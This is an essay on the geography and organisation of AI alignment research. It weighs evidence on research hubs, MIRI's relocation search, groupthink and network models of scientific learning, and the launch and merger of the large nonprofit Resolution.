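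Losing colleagues from their department did not reduce how much scientists published. Waldinger found the same when he counted only colleagues in the same speciality, and the later journal version, *Peer effects in science*, reports that losing even very high-quality local colleagues had no effect. But losing a coauthor of average quality reduced a scientist's output by about 13% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry. Only coauthors from the previous four years mattered, and many of them worked at other universities.

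In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2010) found something similar in modern science when they studied the collaborators of 112 star scientists who died early and unexpectedly. The collaborators' quality-adjusted output fell by 5–8% and didn't recover. MIT News, reporting on an early draft that covered 8,220 coauthors, said output fell most sharply for those whose research overlapped most with the star's. That suggests they lost a source of ideas, not only a famous name to put on papers and grant applications.

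These results conflict less than they seem to. Waldinger found that physicists' output fell a lot when a collaborator left but little when a neighbour did, so a hub may help mainly by turning neighbours into collaborators. Once two people work together, they can continue after one of them moves away. Part of the loss after a coauthor leaves is the missing joint papers, but Waldinger found a loss beyond those.

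Arrivals and departures may also have different effects. A newly arrived inventor brings ideas that nobody nearby has heard, while a dismissed physicist had already taught colleagues much of what they could learn. Murata and Nakajima measured arrivals and Waldinger measured departures, so both could be right. Easier communication doesn't explain why Waldinger found no local effect, because his scientists had no email, though they often wrote to each other by post.

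Beginners seem to gain more from working in the same place than established researchers do. In related work on the same dismissals, also called *Peer Effects in Science*, Waldinger found that the quality of the local faculty mattered greatly to PhD students, who had no professional network elsewhere, but not to professors. According to Clarivate, his 2016 study of the same universities found that losing professors, especially stars, did far more damage than wartime bombing of the buildings. The result for PhD students fits Lin and colleagues' finding that junior people take part in conceiving research mainly when they are onsite. So premise 1 is fairly strong for someone in their first few years but weak for someone who already has collaborators.

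### A field of about a thousand people

It is harder to say how much of this applies to alignment, because the whole field is smaller than many of the clusters in these studies. If 1,000 people live in one city, there are 499,500 possible pairs of collaborators. If they live in ten cities of 100, there are 49,500 possible pairs in the same city, about a tenth as many. But nobody works with 999 people, and a researcher with 99 colleagues nearby may already have as many as they can work with.

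Small specialities lose more when their researchers are dispersed. Twenty theorists spread evenly over ten cities would have one local colleague each. They would gain a great deal from moving to the same city, though it needn't be the one where most other alignment researchers live.

Alignment researchers share a lot of work online, as forum posts, preprints and code, so a newcomer anywhere can read much of what people in Berkeley read. But a newcomer who works elsewhere can't easily get an experienced researcher's reaction to a half-formed idea, or a warning that someone else tried it and gave up. Nobody seems to have measured how much these conversations are worth, and counting patents and papers would be a poor way to do it.

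### Changing jobs and meeting by chance

The second premise is easier to see in individual careers than in data. Much of the early alignment field grew out of the rationalist community, whose members met through LessWrong and similar sites because they wanted to reason better. Many of them settled in Berkeley. When the pandemic scattered them in 2020, they began to discuss whether to go back. In *Location Discussion Takeaways* (2020), an employee of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) estimated that at least 400 rationalists had lived in the Bay Area before the pandemic. The author and Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, had each worked at four different organisations in or near the community. The author thought these moves were possible only because so many rationalists lived in one place.

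Researchers are more likely to find a suitable employer in a city that has more of them. Suppose a researcher has a 10% chance of being a good fit for any one organisation. The chance that at least one suits them is 27% in a city with three organisations and 88% in a city with 20. These figures treat the chances as independent, which they aren't really, because organisations look for similar people. The larger city's advantage may therefore be smaller, but it would have to shrink a lot to disappear.

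Having other kinds of jobs nearby matters too. A programmer who joins a small nonprofit in the Bay Area and dislikes it can go to a software company without moving house or losing friends, which *Location Discussion Takeaways* calls a line of retreat. If a nonprofit is the only employer of its kind in a remote town, people have to commit completely before they know whether it suits them, and those who stop believing in its work may be afraid to leave. A commenter under *The rationalist community's location problem* (2020), the post that started the discussion, added that newcomers need a city with plenty of compatible people outside the group, so that they can join or leave gradually.

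The revival of LessWrong is the best example of what a chance meeting can lead to. Habryka thought it very unlikely that he would have started the project without a social connection to another member, who posts as Vaniver. Vaniver remembered it a little differently. He had laid the groundwork while living in Austin, and had kept in touch with people by flying to reunions and winter gatherings. But he thought Habryka had settled on the project around the time of a New Year's party, a few months after Vaniver moved to the Bay Area. He said living in the same city made it easy to meet everyone whose agreement they needed, though he wasn't sure that video calls would have failed.

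Such stories are limited evidence for the benefits of a hub, because people remember the meetings that led to something, and nobody can list the projects that would have started in Boston or Seattle if fewer people had left for California. Without one dominant hub, people might still have changed employers, but moved to another city to do so. A dense job market also makes it harder for nonprofits to keep staff, because employees with other jobs to fall back on are easy to lose to AI companies that pay more.

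People can also miss these benefits while living nearby. *PSA: The community is in Berkeley/Oakland, not "the Bay Area"* warns that a 45-minute train ride makes a real difference to which events people go to, and that some people move to Berkeley from elsewhere in the Bay Area for that reason. An employer who chooses a cheaper suburb may still pay Bay Area prices while its staff get much less of the benefit.

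### Being near AI companies

According to Brookings' *The case for promoting the geographic and social diffusion of AI development*, most American work on AI happens in the Bay Area, Seattle, New York and Boston. Anthropic and OpenAI are headquartered in San Francisco and Google DeepMind in London, so the main alignment hubs are already near the leading companies.

This could help outside researchers learn which problems company teams are struggling with and what kind of result they would use. The 4% gain that Murata and Nakajima found among inventors with no direct link to the newcomer is the closest thing to evidence for this. But anyone can read a patent once it is published, while employees of AI companies sign confidentiality agreements and often can't share the information that would help outsiders most.

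Access to unreleased models depends much more on contracts than on location. The UK AI Security Institute, based in London, has tested American companies' models before their release, while a Berkeley nonprofit without an agreement gets only the public version. Living nearby may still make an agreement easier to reach, since companies have to trust the people they let in. Premise 3 is strongest for researchers who want to work at a company later, or to persuade its staff to adopt a method.

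### Is an expensive city worth it?

Suppose an organisation spends $300,000 a year on a researcher in the Bay Area and would spend $260,000 on the same person in a cheaper city. Working in the Bay Area would have to raise that person's output by about 15% to justify the extra $40,000 (300 ÷ 260 ≈ 1.15). If Moretti's correlation were entirely causal, a cluster ten times as large would raise output by 17%, just enough to justify the extra cost, while one twice as large would raise it by only 4.8%. If Wiebe's corrected results are right and the effect is close to zero, better matching and access would have to justify nearly all of the extra cost.

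But the field currently has more trouble finding experienced researchers than finding money. A funder who can't find a second good researcher at any salary may gladly pay $40,000 to make the first one 5% more productive. An independent researcher living on savings should conclude that the gain isn't worth the money. The best compromise for many people may be to spend their first years in a hub, when they gain most from it, and keep working with their collaborators after they leave.

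In 2020, people who wanted to leave Berkeley complained about wildfires, blackouts and crime as well as rent. Researchers who all live in the same place may also come to share the same mistakes. But leaving has drawbacks too, and some are hard to see until somebody tries it.

### MIRI looks for a new home

In September 2020, after MIRI had worked in Berkeley for years, one of its employees announced in a comment that MIRI was very seriously considering a move to another country, most likely Canada, or to another part of the United States. The employee listed considerations including the quality of government, the cost of living, clean air, reliable electricity and a low risk of disasters such as a nuclear attack. The list also included culture, on the grounds that people tend to copy those around them and the wrong surroundings can make it harder to be patient or intellectually experimental.

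By November the main options were the Toronto area and rural New Hampshire, within a couple of hours' drive of Boston. *Location Discussion Takeaways*, written in a personal capacity, describes going through a list of acquaintances with housemates to see who might follow MIRI to New Hampshire, and coming up with only five. Its author disliked living in the Bay Area more than most people there did, but recommended staying, with Boston as the second choice and Oxford if the community had to leave the country.

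MIRI kept looking. In December 2020 it announced a change of strategy, and it now mainly wanted a place where its researchers could think clearly. It hoped to find a campus near both nature and a pleasant town, with at least one building and room for more. Staff spent hundreds of hours searching and considered about 30 parts of the United States, but such properties were very rare. When MIRI asked the public for advice in May 2021, it had found promising properties near only two towns, and none in several other places it liked.

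| Place | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Bellingham, Washington | Quiet forest site; homes at about 0.4 times Berkeley's price per square foot | 80–120 minutes' drive from Seattle; few professional jobs; dark winters |
| Peekskill, New York | Less construction needed; New York City 65–75 minutes away by train | Town of 24,000 with few amenities; cold winters |
| Reno, Nevada | Sunny, cheaper and fairly close to the Bay Area | No suitable campus found |
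| Austin, Texas | Lively city with many jobs and communities | No suitable campus found; very hot summers |

At that point MIRI thought there was a 50% chance it would move to a campus near Bellingham, Peekskill or somewhere similar. Otherwise it expected to give up on the campus idea and move into ordinary offices in a city like Reno.

Many of the replies were about weather, ticks and house prices, but the most serious warning was about hiring. Someone who worked at Open Philanthropy, speaking personally, thought both towns were too far from major cities. This could seriously hamper MIRI's ability to hire good people, which they thought was arguably its most important task. People with working partners would be the most likely to refuse, since couples find it much easier to get two jobs in a large city. If each partner had a 30% chance of finding suitable work in a small town, and the chances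 were independent, there would be only a 9% chance that both would find it. MIRI could offer one of them a job, but the other would still have to find work.

Existing staff might not have stayed either. One person who expected to join the move estimated about a 40% chance of giving up after a year or two near Seattle because of seasonal depression. Others pointed out that the train from Peekskill went only as far as Grand Central, so visiting a friend in New York could easily take two hours each way.

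MIRI eventually decided to stay unless something new gave it a reason to leave. It had become less sure of its strategy and didn't want to take on the large cost of a move based on a guess about what the organisation would look like in two or five years. The objections to its favourite sites had also grown stronger. Hiring wasn't the main reason it gave. For the following year, it planned to rely less on its Berkeley office and expected some staff to live and work elsewhere.

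MIRI's decision to stay is only weak evidence that Berkeley was the best place for its research. An organisation can stay in a place it wouldn't choose again, because leaving alone means losing the people who stay behind. The 2020 discussion proposed one solution, an assurance contract, in which people promise to move if enough others sign too. But the new place would have had to be quiet enough for MIRI to think and also have jobs for most of the others.

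## What a field loses by gathering in one place

A hub can last long after it has stopped being the best place for the research if nobody wants to be the first to leave. Residents notice the rent, but other drawbacks are harder to see and affect the whole field. People who talk every day may make the same mistakes, good researchers who can't move may never join, and governments and scientists elsewhere have nobody nearby to ask about alignment.

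### Shared errors

Research groups are independent to the degree that they form judgements and make errors separately. Suppose three groups check a plan for training a model safely, and each has a 30% chance of missing a serious flaw. If they err independently, the chance that all three miss it is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. If they think exactly alike, they all miss it whenever one does, and the chance stays at 30%.

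Most real groups are somewhere in between. If the three reason identically in one case out of ten and independently in the rest, the chance that all of them miss the flaw is 5.4%, twice as high as if they always reasoned independently. As with the ten studies that relied on one theory, adding more groups of the same kind can't remove the shared part of the risk, which is 3% here.

Independent groups also raise more false alarms. If each group wrongly objects to a sound plan 10% of the time, at least one of three independent groups will object 27% of the time, compared with 10% for three groups that always agree. The extra checking might be too much trouble for a spam filter, but for a system that nobody could correct after its release, a week of unnecessary checking does far less harm than a missed flaw.

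Distance alone doesn't make groups independent. Two teams on different continents can rely on the same benchmark, forum and funder, while two on the same corridor may disagree about most things. A hub makes independence harder because people easily hear each other's opinions before they have formed their own.

Perfectly rational people can mislead one another when they share their conclusions but not their evidence, as the philosopher Kevin Zollman (2025) explains in *Beliefs and Social Networks*. In a standard example, players take turns to draw three marbles in private from a bag and announce whether they think it holds more red or more blue. You are fourth in line and draw two blue and one red, but the first player said red and so must have drawn at least two reds. Between you, you have drawn at least as many reds as blues, and if the second and third players also said red, you should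 say red too. Everyone after you reasons the same way, so the whole group can be wrong even if most of the marbles they drew were blue. They could have avoided this by showing each other their marbles. Researchers who hear over lunch that an approach is promising, without hearing why, are in much the same position.

### Why hearing less can help

Sharing the evidence doesn't always solve the problem. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), Zollman adapted a model by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal to study how scientists learn from each other's experiments. It works as follows:

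1. Researchers choose between an old method, whose success rate they know, and a new one that may be better or worse. They can learn about the new method only if somebody uses it.
2. Each researcher starts with a random belief about how likely the new method is to be better, and uses it if that probability is above 0.5.
3. They see their own results and those of the researchers they are connected to, and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule.
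4. They choose again, and continue until everyone has dropped the new method or everyone is almost certain that it is better.

Zollman illustrates the danger with four medical researchers and a new treatment that is in fact better. Two of them try it and get unlucky results. Each result had a 40% chance of occurring if the treatment is better and a 60% chance if it is worse, so each multiplies the odds that the treatment is better by two thirds.

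| Researcher | Belief at the start | Tries the new treatment? | Belief after both results |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | No | 0.18 |
| B | 0.49 | No | 0.30 |
| C | 0.51 | Yes | 0.32 |
| D | 0.66 | Yes | 0.46 |

All four beliefs are now below 0.5, so nobody ever tries the treatment again. The chance of two such results is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. If D hadn't heard about C's result, her belief would have fallen only to about 0.56, and she would have run another experiment, which might have corrected the mistake.

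Zollman then simulated larger groups, running each network 10,000 times. He compared complete networks, where everyone sees everyone's results, with cycles, where researchers form a ring and see only their two neighbours' results. The cycle settled on the better method more often at every size he tried, but it took much longer. When he tested every possible network of six people, those with fewer links tended to be more accurate. In a sparse network, unlucky results reach fewer people, so somebody usually keeps testing the better method, but good results also spread more slowly.

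The result depends heavily on the numbers Zollman chose. His old method succeeds 50% of the time and his new one 50.1%, which makes them very hard to tell apart. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran the model with other settings. With ten researchers and 1,000 trials each per round, the cycle's advantage shrank to less than two percentage points when the better method succeeded 51% of the time, and disappeared at 52.5%. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the cycle was right every time and the complete network 99.12% of the time, but the cycle took 1,977 rounds on average and the complete network took 20.

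Hearing less from one another helps researchers only when they are few, data are scarce and the options are hard to tell apart. Agent foundations fits that description much better than work on jailbreak defences, where researchers are many and experiments are cheap. Unfortunately, small theoretical specialities also gain the most from gathering in one city.

As a remedy, Rosenstock and colleagues suggest that either some researchers keep testing an approach after others have lost faith in it, or everyone agrees to collect more data before dropping it. Twenty theorists sharing an office could do either. But someone has to fund the researchers who persist, because working on an unfashionable idea risks their careers while everyone else benefits from what they learn.

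Besides simulations, some evidence comes from laboratory experiments with people. Zollman cites several in which groups sometimes did better at finding good solutions to a problem when members saw less of each other's work. None of these experiments lasted for years or involved careers, so they are better evidence that the mechanism exists than of how large its effect is in a research field.

### When a leading scientist dies

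Researchers may also avoid a subject because a famous person dominates it. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) studied the subfields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active, at a median age of 61. It used the content of papers, not citations or collaborations, to define each subfield, and compared these subfields with similar ones whose eminent scientist had not died.

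After a star scientist died, former collaborators published less in the subfield, but other scientists published more, by 8.6% on average in an early version of the study. These scientists mostly came from other fields, drew on different literature and wrote a disproportionate number of highly cited papers. Outsiders had apparently been reluctant to challenge a leader on the leader's own subject. The stars don't seem to have kept them out by controlling grants or journals.

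Azoulay and colleagues also found suggestive evidence that fewer outsiders arrived if the star's collaborators were a tight-knit group, relied on a narrow set of techniques or held positions that let them limit access to funding and journals. Alignment has some of these features, but the researchers warn against applying their results to fields with a different structure. The study also does not address location. A famous researcher in Berkeley can deter a student in Warsaw as easily as one nearby, so moving people to other cities might not help much.

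### Is alignment research a closed circle?

Most of the evidence about the field's habits is descriptive. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues examined the field's web forums, careers advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers and prize competitions. They concluded that people interested in existential risk, AI safety and effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good) have merged into one "epistemic community" with shared values and ways of producing knowledge.

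Ahmed and colleagues describe an imaginary student who reads about superintelligence in a university club, debates it on a forum and decides to work on risks from AI. The student then joins a company that builds language models and, in the evenings, reads safety papers posted on the same kind of forum. None of this requires living in a hub. Ahmed and colleagues studied practices rather than locations, but if they are right, much of the field's uniformity spreads online. A new office in Denver whose staff took the same courses and read the same forums would then add less independence than its distance from Berkeley suggests.

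Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* blames geography more directly, arguing that funders and researchers who live and work in the same few buildings can mistake groupthink for truth. Its main example is mechanistic interpretability. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in the subject misguided and attributed it to Anthropic's leaders and to grantmakers. Researchers in language processing have also complained that newcomers to the subject reinvent existing methods.

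The article is journalism and doesn't compare the hubs with anywhere else. A fashion that starts with one company's managers could spread through papers and job adverts as easily as through parties. Researchers also weren't all moving in the same direction. In the week the article came out, Google DeepMind announced that it was partly moving away from mechanistic interpretability. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, so the article's criticism at least extends to the circle that funds the publication.

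Shared errors do less harm if outsiders check the work. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) reports that none of ten alignment papers cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its central claim. Only one person read the papers, and with a sample this small, the true share that cite such a check could be as high as 28%. The measure also misses replications published after the paper they test. But if outside checks are this rare, paying for more of them is probably a cheaper way to get independence than opening an office in a new city.

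### People who cannot move

The field is short of experienced people who can manage others, and they are often the least able to move. A recent graduate may be able to move easily, but an engineering manager of 40 may have children at school, a mortgage and a partner with a career. *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs*, a post from one of the field's forums, argues that many such people never change careers because the jobs require or strongly favour relocation. Potential founders have the same problem, and when they stay out, the field also loses the jobs they would have created.

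Remote work helps only if employers will consider strangers. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently vetted applicants for his new team, told Transformer that hiring someone he already knows is much easier than vetting a random person from the internet. Hiring acquaintances saves a small team a lot of time, but it favours people who already live near the team.

Visa rules keep others out. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new petitions for H-1B visas, a common route for skilled workers, if the worker is outside the United States. The order ran for twelve months and could be extended. An H-1B initially lasts up to three years, so the fee adds at least $33,000 a year over that period, nearly as much as the $40,000 premium assumed earlier for employing someone in the Bay Area. The fee doesn't apply to O-1 visas, which are for people of extraordinary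 ability, or to students already in the country who change their status. It therefore mainly affects capable people abroad who haven't built up a record of prizes and publications, including many experienced managers.

For someone who could get a Global Talent visa, London was a much cheaper destination in 2025 than San Francisco under the new fee. The visa cost £766, plus a health charge of £1,035 a year, or about £5,900 in total for five years. Applicants usually needed an endorsement from an approved body, a requirement that again suits established researchers better than managers.

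### Weak ties to governments and other researchers

The current hubs serve the American and British governments best. Officials in Seoul or Brasília can read papers from Berkeley, but they may also want someone who speaks their language, knows which agency is responsible and can meet at short notice. South Korea is an obvious place for such contacts because its companies make much of the memory used in AI chips.

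Ties to neighbouring research communities are easier to measure. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) studied how often safety researchers write papers with AI ethics researchers, who work on bias, fairness and other present harms. They collected 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They used keywords to classify the papers and their authors as safety, ethics or mixed, and built a network of the 4,564 people who had written at least two of the papers.

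In that network, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics. Only 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher were linked by a chain of five or fewer co-authorships. The figure would be 21.5% if the labels were assigned at random, so the gap is real but not enormous.

Roytburg and Miller also argue that the safety and ethics communities depend on a few people to connect them. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. But when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of that dependence comes from a few prolific authors connecting the whole network and has little to do with the divide between safety and ethics.

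Specialists in most subjects work mainly with each other, and the study doesn't compare its 83.1% with the figure for other pairs of fields, such as computer vision and language processing. It also doesn't measure where researchers work. A paper by two safety researchers counts towards the 83.1% even if one is in Berkeley and the other in London, and an ethics professor and a safety researcher who have lunch every week don't lower it unless they write a paper together.

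The divide can still affect policy. Roytburg and Miller argue that major international reports on AI safety have largely neglected bias and fairness, while UNESCO's recommendations on AI ethics don't address long-term catastrophic risks. A government that listens to only one community gets incomplete advice. Opening more hubs wouldn't correct this if they all recruited from the same side.

### Should there be more hubs?

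*There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* proposes shared offices in cities with many technology workers but no hub, such as Seattle, Los Angeles, Denver, Atlanta and Montreal. Each office would house new organisations, independent researchers and remote staff of organisations elsewhere, and would host events and the local university group. The post also argues, without giving examples, that UK and Bay Area researchers already have distinct identities and priorities, and that the resulting debate improves both groups' work. One likely source of difference is that London researchers work near a government institute, while those in San Francisco work near Anthropic and OpenAI.

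The author raises four objections to the proposal. One is that setting up a good hub takes a lot of time from people who could do other valuable work, which is a serious problem in a field that already lacks managers. An experienced founder could help a local organiser for a few months and then move on, but would arrive with few local contacts.

A local community also struggles to grow without an office, while nobody wants to open an office without a community to use it. Renting a few desks in an existing building would be a cheap way to test demand. A reader of the post suggested asking when a city is ready for a hub, and thought Boston was long overdue for one while Seattle needed more momentum first.

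The author also lists the expense, though the field has more money than it can easily spend. Suppose an office and its staff cost $500,000 a year. If the office brings in five experienced people who would otherwise have stayed out of the field, it adds $100,000 per person to the roughly $300,000 that each already costs. If it brings in only one, it adds $500,000 for that person, and the funder should close the office and pay them to work remotely.

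The last objection is that new hubs might draw people away from places where they would do better work. An office in Denver does no harm to an engineer who was never going to leave, but a student who stays there instead of moving to Berkeley may miss the years in which being near experienced researchers helps most. New hubs therefore make more sense for mid-career professionals than for students, unless they encourage students to spend time elsewhere.

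A new organisation with no local ties shouldn't choose the Bay Area automatically. The area became a hub partly because early members of the field happened to live there, and it is badly placed for some kinds of work. A nine-to-five day in Berkeley starts just as one in London ends, whereas Boston and London share three working hours. People who advise the American government are better off in Washington. The East Coast can't fully replace the Bay Area, because Boston, New York and Washington are too far apart for people to meet every week. The Bay Area is a sensible first choice for researchers who want to influence Anthropic or OpenAI, but a theory group or an evaluator that works mainly with governments has much less reason to be there.

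London is the best-developed alternative. Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute are there, and Oxford and Cambridge are about an hour away by train. The London Initiative for Safe AI offers shared office space, as Constellation does in Berkeley, so a new group can have desks and neighbours without building a community first. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of what people achieve in these offices with what they would have achieved elsewhere, so the case for copying them depends mostly on how many people want to use them.

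### A few hubs with regular exchange

If the field's roughly 600 technical staff were split evenly among four hubs, each would have about 150 people, more than anyone can work with closely. Each small speciality could gather in one hub. Researchers would have more links within their city than between cities, so somebody might test a mistaken consensus in one city before it reached the others. The hubs should share data and code freely, given how much isolation slowed learning in Rosenstock and colleagues' simulations. To protect their independence, each hub could write down its conclusions before hearing the others'.

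Long visits between hubs would cost little. If 60 people each spent two months a year at another hub, at $10,000 each for travel and housing, the total would be $600,000 a year. An average of ten people would be visiting at any time. These visits would also let junior researchers find collaborators they could keep working with after going home.

Researchers could measure how independent the hubs are by hiding the same set of flaws in several models and asking one team in each city to look for them without conferring. Every team will miss the hardest flaws, so the test would also need several teams from a single city for comparison. If teams from different cities miss the same flaws as often as teams from one city do, the extra hubs aren't protecting the field from shared errors, though they may still be worth having for people who can't move.

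## One large organisation or many small ones

How many organisations the field should have is a separate question from how many hubs it should have, because researchers in one city can work for different employers and one organisation can have staff in several cities. People often use the same arguments for both questions, though.

In a 2021 LessWrong discussion, one commenter argued that ten top researchers get far more done in one organisation than in five organisations with two each and a few other people. Geography mattered less to this commenter, who preferred one organisation with people in several places to two separate ones, as long as everyone communicated a lot. Another replied that communication takes disproportionately more effort as an organisation grows, and that small groups with some central coordination often do better than one organisation that has to run everything. People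 advise start-ups to outsource work that isn't central to them for the same reason.

Whether one large organisation or many small ones is better depends on how many people are involved. A group of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so ten researchers in one organisation form 45 pairs, while five organisations of two contain only 5 in total. The other 40 pairs are chances to collaborate, but they also take time. If every pair talks for half an hour a week, each of the ten spends 4.5 hours a week talking, which is probably worth it, so they can work as one team. In an organisation of 60 run the same way, each person would spend 29.5 hours, so an organisation of that size needs some structure that spares people most of those conversations.

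### Resolution

Seven people launched Resolution in June 2026 to find out whether a large nonprofit could speed up alignment theory. Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, leads the research. Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau came from the Institute's alignment team, which had run a £30 million funding programme called the Alignment Project. Daniel Murfet, who had given up a tenured post to work on alignment, came from Timaeus with Jesse Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and Marco Cozzi. They first called it Sequent but renamed it two weeks later because a friend's start-up already had that name (*Geoffrey Irving's Shortform*).

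Most of Resolution's staff will work together in Berkeley, with others working remotely from London, Melbourne and elsewhere. It aims to have 40 to 80 FTEs two years after its launch. Eighty would be about a tenth of the field's technical staff at the end of 2026, if there are roughly 800. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*, within a couple of months Resolution had merged with Timaeus and was approaching 30 staff.

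Resolution initially hoped to raise $100–150 million, and Coefficient Giving granted it $160 million. Resolution announced that $108 million of this is a base grant and the other $52 million depends on both successful hiring and the need for computing. Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood Research runs on a $36 million grant. At the $300,000 per person assumed earlier, 60 people would cost $18 million a year, so the base grant alone could pay for them for six years. Resolution pays more than most nonprofits, but it evidently also expects to spend a lot on computing for its AI agents.

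### Do the research lines need each other?

Resolution's founders don't know of any single approach that is very likely to work. They want to pursue several at once, and they expect partial successes to fill each other's gaps.

Their main example comes from their own work. Timaeus uses singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of how neural networks learn and generalise, to find out when in training an intervention would most change a model's behaviour. The founders compare this to finding the knobs without knowing how to set them. The UK AI Security Institute's alignment team works on scalable oversight, which covers debate and other ways to supervise models whose work people can't easily check. Oversight could show how to set the knobs, but it works poorly unless researchers know which habits a model is likely to learn, and they might be able to find that out using learning theory.

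Debate has a similar gap. Game theorists may be able to prove that honesty wins once neither debater can gain by changing strategy, but the proof is useless if training never brings real models to that point. Predicting whether it will requires a theory of learning.

Suppose each of two research lines has a 20% chance of solving a problem by itself and a further 30% chance of partial success. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one line solves it is 36%. If two partial successes can always be combined into a solution, the chance of solving it rises by 9 percentage points (0.3 × 0.3) to 45%.

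That is a large gain, but it depends heavily on the word "always". Two half-finished theories can rest on contradictory assumptions, and Resolution still only hopes to find most of the combinations it describes. The combination it has most experience of also weakens the case for merging, because the founders noticed how well their work fitted together while they worked for separate organisations, a government institute and a nonprofit.

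One argument for a single large organisation is that separate organisations exchange ideas too rarely. If superintelligence arrives in three years, groups that share ideas every six months would have only 6 exchanges before then, compared with about 150 if they talked every week. An idea that has to go back and forth four times would take two years at the slower rate and a month at the faster one.

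Six months is only an illustration, though, and nobody has measured how often alignment groups talk. Two theorists in Berkeley can have lunch every week whoever employs them, and Resolution's Berkeley staff may talk to people from ARC nearby more often than to their own colleagues in Melbourne. So the argument partly supports sharing a city, which doesn't require a merger. A common employer would also let people start joint projects without negotiating over money, credit or confidentiality. That could matter a good deal, since Waldinger's physicists suffered when they lost coauthors but hardly at all when they lost nearby colleagues.

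Frequent exchange is also riskier for theorists than for most researchers, because they are few and have little data. Under those conditions, Zollman's simulated scientists gave up on the better method too early. Resolution could guard against this by paying a team to continue with an idea that its other teams have abandoned. An independent group that wanted to continue would have to persuade a funder, who has probably heard other researchers' doubts about the idea.

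A large organisation may also find it easier to admit failure. Irving told Tom Reed of the *80,000 Hours Podcast* that he wants Resolution to publish obstacles as well as successes, since companies would know to abandon a method if it were proved unworkable. A small organisation built around one method would lose its reason to exist if it published such a proof, whereas Resolution's researchers could move to another team. They may still be reluctant to abandon a method, because people get attached to their theories even when their salaries are safe.

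### Sharing security, computing and fundraising

Resolution also makes a more practical argument for size. AI companies may wait a long time before widely releasing their most capable models, and may refuse to share them with outside researchers who lack good security. Much of the cost of security is the same for ten people as for 60. If this fixed cost were $3 million a year, an organisation of 60 would pay $50,000 per person, while six organisations of ten would each pay $300,000 per person, doubling their cost of employing a researcher.

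This seems the best argument for a large organisation, at least while outside researchers need models that the public can't use. Small organisations could get some of the same benefit by renting space and computers in one secure building, but a company might prefer to deal with a single management it trusts. But if the organisations merged, one careless employee could cause every team to lose access.

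Resolution would like to share its automation tools with smaller organisations, but it isn't clear whether the security needed for access to the best models would allow this. If Resolution can't share them, groups outside it could fall behind even if their ideas are just as good.

*A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* proposed a central organisation for a different kind of security. Because some ideas about AI might be dangerous to publish, the best researchers would work in one place where they could speak freely to each other and say little to outsiders. The list's author thought MIRI had failed to become such a place but could still do so with several small internal teams on different approaches. Resolution has the small teams but plans to publish quickly by default, after checking whether the work could be misused. Publishing quickly makes Resolution more useful to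 other groups but removes one reason to join it.

The need for computing is less clearly a reason to have a large staff. Dai (2019) argued in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* that companies stop growing because coordination costs rise faster than the number of employees, and that sufficiently capable AI workers would remove many of these costs. But if AI agents can take over most of the labour, ten researchers with a large computing budget might do the work of sixty and need far fewer meetings. A funder who accepts the second argument could divide the computing budget among several small groups.

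Raising money is easier for one organisation than for six, and in this case Coefficient took only six weeks from the first conversation to confirming the grant. Hazell's estimates imply that the average grantmaker handles $17–33 million a year, so $160 million is what five to nine of them would normally give away in a year. Sixteen grants of $10 million would have taken far more of grantmakers' attention.

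In a comment in *More centralisation*, the head of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, argues that funders have tended to underrate large organisations. The commenter also thinks that large organisations cope better with legal risks that individual grantees otherwise have to take on themselves. The commenter grants that funders have a reason to spread their money across organisations, and acknowledges that someone who runs a large organisation would naturally hold this view. *AI safety undervalues founders* similarly complains that grantmakers have sometimes deliberately slowed the growth of new organisations. If that is true, the field has so many small groups partly because funders kept them small, and their number is weak evidence about which size works best.

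Still, what is convenient for the funder doesn't necessarily advance research. Resolution accepts that its size gives it an advantage in raising money, and promises to speak up for smaller organisations. The base grant also includes a small regranting budget, which Resolution will use to fund outside projects it chooses. This may help groups that Coefficient has no time to assess, but they would be asking for money from an organisation that competes with them for staff. Coefficient is currently Resolution's only funder.

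Spreading research across organisations matters most to someone who wants at least one approach to survive. Suppose there are six research lines, and any organisation has a 20% chance of collapsing within five years because its leaders fall out or its money runs out. The chance of losing all six lines is 0.006% if each is in its own independent organisation and 20% if they share one. An average of 4.8 lines survive either way, but merging the organisations makes losing everything about 3,000 times as likely. Real organisations share funders and reputations, which would shrink the difference without removing it.

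### Where the senior people come from

Resolution admitted at its launch that funders were already struggling to spend their money because so few experienced researchers were available to join founding teams. It also admitted that it might worsen the shortage by recruiting the same people. It doesn't plan to hire people who still need a lot of mentoring, and acknowledges that this could reduce their opportunities.

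The damage depends on how much a recruit's former colleagues relied on them. A senior researcher might supervise three juniors who are each half as productive. If the juniors' output halves when the senior leaves, the field loses the equivalent of 75% of a senior researcher's work. The senior would have to become 75% more productive at Resolution to make up for it, which is a lot to expect from better colleagues and more computing. Moving the whole team together avoids this loss, so merging with Timaeus was probably much less harmful than hiring the same number of people one by one from different groups.

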